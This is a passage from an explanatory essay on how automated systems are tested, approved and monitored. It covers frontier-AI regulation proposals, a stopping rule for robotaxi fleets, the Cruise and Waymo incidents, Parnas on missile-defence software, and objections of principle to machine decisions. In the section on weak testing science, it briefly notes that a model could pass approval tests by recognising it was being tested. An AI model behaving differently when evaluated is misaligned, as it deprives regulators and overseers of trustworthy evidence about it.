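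California may move sooner. In November its government published recommendations that would require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. Licensed testers would have to give the state their unredacted findings, which is stricter than METR's arrangement with OpenAI. Officials could also order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court. The recommendations are not binding, and the state does not yet have the power to order such a shutdown, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom has already signed two laws that prepare for this system. One sets up a framework for independent testing organisations, and the other creates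 a register of AI auditors.

Australia's government has proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. Mills reported in November that the bill had not passed.

On 30 November Amodei published his own outline for a federal law. Under it, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities had passed certain limits without matching progress in safety. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try this, but with a 14-day wait.

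Under an earlier Anthropic draft, the government could have blocked a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. No existing test gives its result in dollars or deaths, so an official would have to estimate real damage from a result like "broke into one simulated network 12 times out of 12", and the developer could dispute every step of that estimate.

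Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's outline had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some critics find it too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Such a ban would apply regardless of a model's test results.

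### The case against compulsory approval

A full 60-day compulsory review would have taken up most of the roughly ten weeks between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. During a review, people go without whatever good the model could do, including finding flaws in software before criminals find them. That is a real loss, but two months is not long by the standards of medicine or aviation, and developers have recently chosen delays of similar length themselves. Trump also warns that strict rules would let China catch up. Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports, but his plan would be much less effective if China could still get the chips.

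Another objection is *regulatory capture*, when a regulator serves the industry it supervises. Few people outside the big developers know how to test these models, so an approving agency would probably hire from those developers and rely on them for access and explanations, as the FAA relied on Boeing. Large companies can also afford reviews that might ruin a small competitor. The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit this by scaling a company's duties to its revenue and resources. Capture is a good reason to insist that testers publish without the developer's consent, but a weaker reason to have no approval at all, because the developer would then decide alone.

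The objection that the science is weak is harder to answer. An approval rule needs a pass mark, and METR could not estimate Sol's capability to within a factor of 20. OpenAI changed some of its behaviour tests on 22 September, 19 days after releasing Astra, and added the model's results on the new versions to its safety report. If the tests are still changing that fast, a legal standard based on them could soon be out of date. Approval might also give false assurance, because a model could pass by recognising that it was being tested.

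This objection applies much more to behaviour than to capability. An agency doesn't need a settled theory of testing to interpret 12 successful break-ins out of 12, and it could reasonably hold back a model on that evidence until the developer showed that its safeguards worked. But it could not reasonably certify that a model will behave well, because AISI itself describes finding new kinds of failure in advance as an "urgent and open technical question". A law could therefore let an agency block a model's release without requiring it to vouch for the models it allows.

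Finally, a government can't enforce an approval requirement for every model. Anyone can download the published weights of an *open-weight* model, remove the safeguards and run it at home. A government can fine a domestic company that publishes weights without permission, but it can't recall the copies, and it may have no authority over a foreign developer. AISI thinks open-weight models may match the hacking skills it measured in the Astra models as early as 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

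If that is right, refusing to approve a model like Astra would keep its capabilities out of general circulation for perhaps a year. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how well companies and public bodies use it to repair their systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is already telling them to patch flaws within hours and to disconnect from the internet anything that doesn't need it.

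## How much can be left to monitoring after approval?

An authority that cannot measure a system's failure rate before release can approve a small amount of use and monitor the results. The release then becomes part of the test, and the public shares the risk. How much can be left to monitoring depends largely on how many people the system would hurt before anyone noticed, and on whether someone would then stop it.

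### A stopping rule for a robotaxi fleet

In a *staged release*, the developer starts with a few machines in easy conditions and adds more as evidence builds up. A robotaxi company might begin with 50 cars in one district in dry weather. It should write down beforehand which results will allow it to run 500 cars and which will make it stop, because a company that decides afterwards can usually find a reason to expand.

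The company will check its record again and again, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. One rule that allows for this compares two explanations of the record: the fleet is as deadly as human drivers, or it is twice as deadly. Suppose the fleet has had *k* deaths over a distance in which human drivers would have caused *m* on average. That record is

*L* = 2<sup>*k*</sup> × e<sup>−*m*</sup>

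times as probable if the fleet is twice as deadly. If the company stops when *L* reaches 20, the rule has at most a 5% chance of ever stopping a fleet that is exactly as deadly as human drivers, however long it drives. In practice this means stopping once *k* reaches 4.3 + 1.44*m*, so five deaths in the first 43 million miles would be enough.

In October 2025, about 2,000 Waymo cars were driving roughly 2 million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The table applies the rule to an imaginary fleet with the same weekly mileage, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark.

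| The fleet's true death rate | Average deaths before the rule stops it | Deaths human drivers would have caused over that distance | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the human rate | 17 | 8.5 | 7.4 years |
| Five times | 6.6 | 1.3 | 14 months |
| Ten times | 5.5 | 0.6 | 6 months |

A fleet 20% deadlier than human drivers has only about a one in five chance of ever triggering the rule.

A larger fleet would trigger the rule sooner, but after the same number of deaths. Starting with a small fleet mainly limits the harm done while people are still working out what happened. If a fleet is ten times as deadly as human drivers and the company takes four weeks to act, about one more person dies in that time if the fleet drives 2 million miles a week, and about nine more if it drives 20 million.

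The company can also apply the rule to injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths. A fleet that injures people at twice the human rate would trigger the rule after about 17 injuries, in less than six weeks. If its death rate were also twice the human rate, the chance of a death by then would be about one in five. But a fleet with few injuries and an occasional terrible crash would not trigger the rule.

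### Koopman and Templeton

Brad Templeton, an entrepreneur who had advised Google's self-driving car project, defended this kind of release in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* (2017). He was answering people who took RAND's figures to mean that nobody could ever test a self-driving car. He argued that testers need to show only that the car is unlikely to be much worse than a human driver, not that it is better. Society already treats new drivers this way, giving teenagers a licence after a basic test and taking it away if their record is bad. Developers would first use simulation, test tracks and supervised driving, then release the car and track it closely, so that a car far below the safety goal would come off the road very quickly.

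Koopman objects that a driverless trial makes the public bear the risk of the test. With no trained safety driver on board to catch mistakes, the first sign of a fault may be an injured pedestrian. Early miles without a death are also weak evidence of safety, since a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have a 90% chance of completing its first million miles without one. In *The Insufficient Testing Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) criticize companies for often planning to win public confidence with a comparatively small amount of road testing.

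The table partly supports each of them. The rule catches a terrible fleet within months, as Templeton expects, but five or six people die first. It takes years to catch a fleet that is only twice as bad. Teenagers are also a poor comparison because a software fault can affect every car in a fleet, while a teenager's bad habit affects only one car.

Templeton's best point is that developers revise the software long before any version has driven hundreds of millions of miles, so nobody will ever get full proof for any one version. That weakens the case for waiting for proof, but it also weakens the monitoring, because the table assumes that the fleet's death rate stays the same for up to seven years.

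### Cruise and the pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. The Cruise car first detected the woman 38 seconds before hitting her, but its software did not account for the possibility that the other car might hit her. To avoid her, the Cruise car would have had to command the brakes 0.78 seconds before contact, when she had just landed in its lane, and it did not begin braking until 0.25 seconds before contact.

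The worse failure came after the crash. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software mistook the crash for a side collision, after which the car was supposed to clear the road. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ruling out even the higher rate by driving alone would take about 30 million miles, so road tests were unlikely to find the fault. Simulation could have found it if someone had asked what the car would do with a person under it. Cruise ran extensive simulations of comparable situations only after the crash, and its review took about three weeks.

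A count of crashes wouldn't have revealed such a rare fault either. Investigators found it by examining one crash in detail, and to do that they needed the company to tell them what had happened. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped (California DMV, 2023). The department heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after that meeting.

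Cruise's lawyers at Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, so their account rests mainly on Cruise's staff and documents. They concluded that staff had played, or tried to play, the full video for officials, but that internet problems probably interfered in some meetings. Even by their account, nobody pointed out the dragging, the most important fact, because Cruise meant to let the "video speak for itself".

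On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds that Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its entire driverless fleet. It later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a written report to NHTSA that omitted the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had gone out of business.

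### Waymo and the school buses

All American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 Waymo cars began stopping for such buses and then driving past them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August that changed how the car predicts what other road users will do. An older feature was meant to keep the car from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the school bus, so the car drove on.

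The older feature had not changed, so testing only the new code would have missed the fault. A routine test with a stopped school bus could have caught it. Waymo could also have run both versions on the same recordings of stopped school buses and examined every case where they behaved differently. Waymo does not explain in its report why its tests before release missed the fault.

Monitoring did find the fault. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, identified the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

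The Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests in early December, but recorded two or three more violations afterwards, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Testing the software without the people who assist it would not have caught this error.

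In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The fix may still have helped, because the period after it was much longer than the period before and could contain most of the incidents even if the rate had dropped. Outsiders can't check, because the total is confidential in NHTSA's filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

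### Which evidence survives an update?

After an update, earlier tests of the brakes and sensors usually still count, and engineers can rerun recorded scenes on the new version. The old version's crash record counts only as far as the two versions behave alike. That is hard to judge from the list of changes, as the school-bus fault shows.

The FDA deals with this by letting makers of medical software submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, the results required and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without applying again. For example, a maker of eye-screening software might get permission to retrain it for a new camera as long as its sensitivity stays above 85% on a fixed set of images. The acceptance criterion is again set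 in advance, but this works only for changes the maker foresaw and side effects the tests cover.

UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies to new cars, requires carmakers to have an audited process for software updates. They must go back to the approval authority before releasing an update that affects something the authority approved. US federal rules don't require this. Waymo's committee decided on the school-bus fix on 30 October, and cars began receiving it six days later. Waiting for an official could have delayed a repair that children needed, but the same rules had also let Waymo release the faulty version without official approval.

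Releasing each update to a few cars first is a sensible compromise, though a small trial can miss a fault like this one. Waymo's 12 citations came over about 50 days, roughly one every four days across the fleet. If only 5% of the cars had received the August release, the first citation would have come after about 12 weeks on average. To notice the fault sooner, Waymo would have had to check every encounter with a school bus itself.

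### What monitoring needs

Operators must report failures even when they would rather not. A standing federal order requires companies to report crashes of automated cars, and when a Waymo car struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day (NHTSA, 2026). But the order doesn't cover cars that pass a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation because of a media report, and Austin had a good count of these incidents only because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses.

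A count of failures is hard to interpret without *exposure data*, a record of how often the machine could have failed. By January, Waymo had received 24 violations in Austin for illegally passing school buses, while the school district had issued more than 7,000 to all vehicles. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo was confident it did better than human drivers around school buses and said its cars encountered thousands of the buses a week nationwide. Waymo may be right, but nobody has published how many stopped buses its cars or human drivers encountered in Austin. A police official there looked at repeat violations instead, and said that about 98% of the people who received one violation did not receive a second, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing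 school buses*.

Someone must also have the power to stop the system from operating. *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (CBS News, 2025) reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were boarding and leaving buses, and that Waymo refused. The district could not compel it to comply. The NTSB can investigate and make recommendations but cannot enforce them, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). California's motor vehicle department had the power to stop Cruise and used it within about three weeks. The FAA also had the power to ground the 737 MAX but let it keep flying after the first crash.

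A company can respond to a fault by suspending only part of its service. Templeton suggested keeping cars out of the situations they handle badly until engineers fix the fault. In 2026, Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy for the risk of its cars driving into floodwater on faster roads, according to NHTSA (2026). It could have restricted its cars around Austin's schools in the same way.

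### Failures that nobody reports

Wrongly refused benefits are harder to detect than crashes, which leave damage, witnesses and usually a police report. When software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the person gets a letter and may believe it. Others know the decision is wrong but can't face an appeal, and few of them can tell whether software or a person made the mistake. Few of the people Michigan wrongly accused of fraud appealed.

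Missed diagnoses are even harder to detect. When eye-screening software such as IDx-DR refers a healthy person to a specialist, the specialist discovers the mistake. When it wrongly clears someone who has the disease, that person goes home without seeing a specialist. If their sight fails years later, a doctor may reasonably assume that the disease developed after the test. A clinic that relied on feedback from specialists would therefore learn about false alarms but very few missed cases.

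Fully examining a random sample of the people the software clears can reveal cases it missed. At the accuracy and disease rate in the IDx-DR trial, about 3% of those people have the disease, so examining 300 would reveal about ten missed cases. A benefits agency can likewise reopen a random sample of refusals, but it has to do so promptly, because a refund a year later will not restore a home the claimant has already lost.

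## Which objections would remain if the machine passed every test?

A clinic or a benefits agency can use random checks to learn how often its software is wrong. Some people would object to the software even if it were never wrong. One way to identify them is to ask each objector what test result would make them withdraw their objection.

Some people can name a result that would satisfy them and that testers could obtain before anyone uses the machine. Others would be satisfied only by a result from real use. A third group has an *objection of principle*. They object to a machine making the decision however well it performs, so no result would satisfy them. The table shows which result, if any, would answer each objection from earlier cases.

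| Objection | Result that would answer it | Available before use? |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Check might discriminate | A trial with even error rates | Yes |
| Michigan's software accused innocent people | A hand-checked sample in which the findings were correct | Yes |
| 737 MAX pilots might react too slowly | A simulator test with ordinary pilots and a false sensor reading | Yes |
| A robotaxi might kill more people than human drivers do | Hundreds of millions of miles of driving | Mostly not |
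| A Patriot might mistake friendly aircraft for missiles | Tens of thousands of friendly flights in wartime | No |
| Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons | Evidence of reliability, including in battle | Only in part |
| Robodebt had no legal basis | None, though a new law could have supplied one | – |
| Governments should not judge citizens' future behaviour from past data | None | – |
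| Mass surveillance is incompatible with democracy | None | – |

People may not know what test result would satisfy them until the result arrives, and some will then ask for another test. Someone who says that no result would satisfy them isn't necessarily right, since they may only be stubborn, but others have to judge their objection by its premises instead of by data.

### Parnas and the missile shield

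In 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Under his Strategic Defense Initiative, software would have to detect a Soviet attack, distinguish warheads from decoys, and direct weapons, many of them in orbit. David Parnas, who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, joined the program's advisory panel on computing but resigned in June 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained that he had resigned because he thought nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting this software, and that he did not object to weapons research in general.

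The programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviets could change on the day of an attack. Nobody could test the system in realistic conditions before a war. Engineers test-fly military aircraft after even minor software changes, and bugs still appear in battle. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Parnas had heard of programmers being flown to Navy ships by helicopter, and of debugging notes left on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A nuclear war would end before programmers could make such repairs.

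He didn't think mathematical proof would help either. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Nobody could write a trustworthy specification without knowing what the decoys would look like. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded."

The panel he had left, the Eastport Study Group, disagreed. In *Summer Study 1985* (1985), it judged the software feasible but conceded that a full-scale test was impossible short of war. It pointed out that nobody had tested America's whole nuclear force either. Planners relied on that force because one missile's failure doesn't generally cause another's, so if a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, they can expect about 80% of a large number to do so. The group wanted the defences to be similarly made up of loosely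 connected parts, so that planners could predict the whole system's performance from tests of a few parts. It estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20% in some cases. It also proposed extensive simulation and regular drills in which the deployed system would receive simulated data.

The group's argument depends on the stations failing independently. Suppose there are 100 orbiting stations, each with an 80% chance of working. If they fail independently, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.2<sup>100</sup>, practically zero. But suppose they share software, and there is a 20% chance that the enemy has a decoy that fools it. On average 80 stations still work, but there is a 20% chance that all 100 fail. Simulation can miss such a decoy, and loose coordination gives no protection against it.

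Another defense of the system, *Computing for SDI* (1985), a note in the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. Parnas had not claimed that one did; his difficulty was the missing specification. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found a significant probability that software problems would make the system fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which argued for the system, reported this finding and rejected it.

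The two sides also had different acceptance criteria. Parnas judged the software by whether it could keep Reagan's promise. The Eastport group expected early versions only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, and even a shield that might not work could create that doubt. In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz answered critics that proposing national policy had not been the group's job. Their answer was fair, but nobody can say how reliable a shield must be without stating its purpose.

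The United States never built the system, so events did not settle the dispute. Parnas objected to the lack of evidence, and a few successful defences against real attacks would have answered him. A robotaxi company can gather such evidence by starting with 50 cars, but a country cannot test a shield against real nuclear attacks on a small scale. When this evidence is unavailable, the decision depends on what else people can fall back on. A country could accept the risk of an unproven shield if it kept its other deterrents, but not if it gave them up because it had the shield.

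### A right to reasons and a hearing

Many people think an authority that takes something important from someone owes that person its reasons and a chance to answer them. A machine cannot listen to an answer, and learned software often produces a score without a reason, so on this view a machine should not make such decisions alone. Better accuracy would not remove the objection, because people are entitled to reasons even when the decision is right.

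American courts have treated hearings partly as a matter of principle and partly as a way to avoid mistakes. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required officials to offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it made the need for such a hearing depend partly on the risk of a wrong decision. A machine's good test results could show that this risk is low and so weaken the claim to a hearing.

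Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubted in a 2020 article that people have a general right to a human decision, and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Officials often give incomplete reasons for their decisions and may not know their real ones. A program that applies written rules can print the exact rule and figures it used, and a tester can change one fact and run it again, which nobody can do with an official.

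This reply defeats the claim that only people can give reasons, but somebody still has to listen to the claimant. A person on an appeal panel could do that, as long as the panel can change the decision and acts before the claimant loses the money. The argument therefore supports a right of appeal and counts against software whose reasons nobody can state, but it doesn't show that a person must make every first decision.

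### Someone to answer for the deaths

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial for the aircraft's attack.

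The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could choose wrong targets, and the machine has since learned from its own experience. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander ordered the mission, but if the machine really chose its own target, a court would be punishing the commander for something they did not control. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that a victim's family could recognise.

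Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, including those of enemy soldiers. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical. He compares these weapons most closely to child soldiers, who act on their own but are too young to bear full blame.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) replies that the machine in Sparrow's argument is incoherent, because it makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. If it doesn't make genuine decisions, the people who built and used it are responsible, as they are for any other weapon. Sparrow accepts something like this for the weapons of 2007, which he compares to long-range artillery, but his argument is about more independent machines.

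Another reply is that a senior officer could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish someone for events they could not control, but this is less unfair if the officer knew the risk and was free to refuse. Still, agreeing to accept a penalty does not make the officer deserve blame, and Sparrow's argument requires someone who does.

Testing can weaken Sparrow's objection but not remove it. If testers find that a weapon confuses civilian vehicles with tanks in towns, a commander who sends it into a town is plainly to blame for the result. The more the testers know about where a weapon fails, the more it resembles artillery. But no test can show that a weapon will never fail, so somebody has to be responsible for the failures that nobody predicted. Governments can decide by law who that is before they use the weapon.

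Sparrow doubts that requiring a person to approve each shot will solve the problem for long. Battles are getting faster, enemies can jam the radio link, and armies that wait for human approval may lose to those that don't. In his later paper, *Robots and Respect*, he observes that armed forces that once kept their distance from autonomous weapons had begun to speculate about using them widely.

### Dignity

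Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on unlawful killings, told its Human Rights Council in 2013 that letting machines decide whom to kill might be wrong even if they obeyed the law of war. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, had made a similar argument the year before. On this view, deliberately killing someone can be acceptable only if a person has considered whether to do it and could have chosen mercy. A machine processes sensor data without understanding death, so no one has considered whether to kill its victims. Similarly, some people object to machine sentencing because a sentence is supposed to express a community's condemnation, and a machine cannot condemn anyone.

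Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, replies that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot in self-defence, because losing a robot matters less. Arkin cites a US Army survey from Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. A family in a war zone might well care more about surviving than about whether a person or a machine decides when to fire.

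Tests could at least partly support or refute Arkin's claim, but nobody has yet shown that it is true. If it were true, people who hold the dignity view would have to say how many additional civilian deaths they would accept to keep humans making the decision. Some might accept none, which would make their view a strong preference rather than an absolute principle.

The dignity view also has trouble with ordinary weapons, because a gunner who shells a position doesn't consider each person there either. Defenders of the view can answer that the gunner has chosen that place and moment, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may not know where or when it will strike. This answer is good for a weapon that searches a large area for days, but much weaker for one that attacks only tanks, in one valley, for half an hour.

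### Judgements that belong to people

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. He was alarmed that some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do certain things even if they could. He thought judging or counselling people requires an understanding that comes from living a human life. John McCarthy had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because it was about what computers can do rather than what they ought to do.

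Part of his case depends on what computers can do. He wrote that they should not be given tasks that demand wisdom because nobody knew how to make them wise, so this objection might no longer apply if someone found out how. His other objections would remain even if the machine passed every test.

The usual reply is that human judges often fall far short of wisdom. In a 2011 analysis of 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on parole, the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. Critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in a session, which could explain much of the fall. Better evidence comes from American asylum cases, where a 2007 study found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants and another to 5%.

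These figures disprove the claim that people always judge better, but not the claim that people should make certain judgements even if they make them badly. Many countries keep juries for a similar reason. Citizens are supposed to share in the decision to punish, and nobody has to prove first that juries are more accurate than judges. A community may reasonably reserve some decisions for people, but it should admit that this will harm some of those being judged, as it harmed the Colombians who got the wrong judge in the Miami court.

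### Which motive do people have?

Surveys that merely ask whether people trust machines mix objections about errors with objections of principle. Some experiments come closer to separating them.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react to a machine's mistakes. In the largest, 1,036 people guessed where an American state ranked by number of airline passengers, and could bet on their own guess or on a statistical model's. An exact answer earned a dollar, and each rank of error cost 15 cents. The model was wrong by about 4 ranks on average and the participants by about 8, so betting on the model paid an average of 49 cents instead of 30.

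Before betting, some participants saw ten practice forecasts by the model, some made ten of their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the original data, confirms the results and gives the counts behind these percentages:

| What participants saw before betting | Number of participants | Bet on the model |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 267 | 54% |
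| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

People were less willing to use the model after seeing it make mistakes, even when their own mistakes were larger. Seeing people make mistakes reduced confidence in people much less. Across the five experiments, 741 participants saw both the model's results and a human's, and 610 of them saw the model do better. People were similarly reluctant to use the model when the alternative was a stranger's guesses, so pride in their own guesses cannot fully explain the reluctance.

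Hardly anyone has a moral objection to a computer that ranks states by number of airline passengers. These participants were reacting to evidence, though they held the machine to a stricter standard than themselves. This matters for public trials, because a trial that shows a machine is better than people also shows its mistakes.

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine experiments on matters of life and death. In the first, about 240 people read that either a human driver or a computer program would make life-and-death decisions in a new car. They rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The human driver scored 4.33 and the program 2.80.

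That experiment doesn't separate the motives, since participants may have assumed that the program would drive worse. In later experiments, participants therefore learned how a medical or military decision had turned out. They still thought it less appropriate for a machine to decide, even when the outcome was good. Their unease was associated with the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel, which is close to what Heyns and Weizenbaum argued.

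But a good outcome in one case doesn't show that a machine is reliable, so some participants may still have been worried about the next case. People also became more accepting when the machine only gave advice or when the researchers made its greater expertise especially obvious, but not when the researchers made it seem more capable of feeling. The average of 2.80 is also only slightly below the middle of the scale. Many people seem to have an objection of principle that they would give up for a large enough benefit.

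Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four experiments with 2,604 people. Participants expected artificial advisers to favour the greatest total benefit, even at some individual's expense, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned that way. So people may object to the moral view they expect from a machine as well as to the machine itself. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) notes that researchers now dispute whether people avoid algorithms by default. It reports three experiments, with 841 participants, on how people weigh control over a decision against a better result in financial and romantic choices.

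These studies show what people feel, which is useful to anyone who wants to introduce a machine, but they cannot show whether the objections are right.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

European law gives people some protection from machine decisions, however accurate the machine is. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, people have a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes no exception for software that performs well.

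The law makes three other exceptions. A company may use a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract or if the person has explicitly agreed, and a government may authorise one by law with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. The law therefore treats a human decision as something people are normally entitled to but can give up. Britain has gone further with a 2025 act that allows most fully automated decisions as long as people can challenge them and get a human to intervene.

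The EU's restriction on decisions based "solely" on automated processing left a gap where one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A German bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency gave only general information. It argued that it supplied scores and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could have said that a member of its staff made the decision, and SCHUFA could have said that it hadn't made one.

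The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. Since February 2025 it has banned software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. The ban applies even if the developer shows that the predictions are accurate.

### What a human reviewer adds

Much of this law relies on a human reviewer. European data protection authorities say that the review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But a reviewer with full authority may still do little more than confirm the machine's decision.

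In a German experiment published in 2023, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, about 80% of their readings were correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced readers were right only about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced only about 45%. Michigan's investigators and the Patriot crews also deferred to their machines. In 2022 the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 government policies that required human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide it.

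There are exceptions. When a fault gave child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, some wrong risk scores, the staff were more likely to override those than the correct ones. They also had information about each family besides the score.

Even an attentive reviewer can make the results worse. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but overturns a share *d* of its correct decisions. The share of wrong decisions after review is

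*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*d*

It is harder for a reviewer to improve on a more accurate machine. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches half of those errors, review helps only if the reviewer overturns fewer than about 2.6% of the correct decisions. At 3%, the final error rate is 5.35%, slightly higher than without review.

An agency can test how well its reviewers catch the machine's errors by slipping in some cases with deliberately wrong recommendations. It can't judge this from how often reviewers agree with the machine, because a 99% agreement rate could mean an excellent machine or an inattentive reviewer. If a reviewer approves 20 of the deliberately wrong recommendations in a row, the reviewer probably catches fewer than 14% of errors. Agencies can also ask reviewers to reach their own view before they see the machine's.

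Public approval is a poor guide to whether human review works. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a follow-up to the forecasting experiments, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts. The amount they could adjust them made no difference, even when it was severely limited. Allowing small adjustments is an easy way to get people to use a good algorithm, but an agency could also win acceptance for a bad one by adding a reviewer who can change almost nothing.

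A reviewer who merely confirms satisfies neither kind of objector. The machine's errors remain, and nobody has heard or considered the person concerned.

### The cost of confusing the objections

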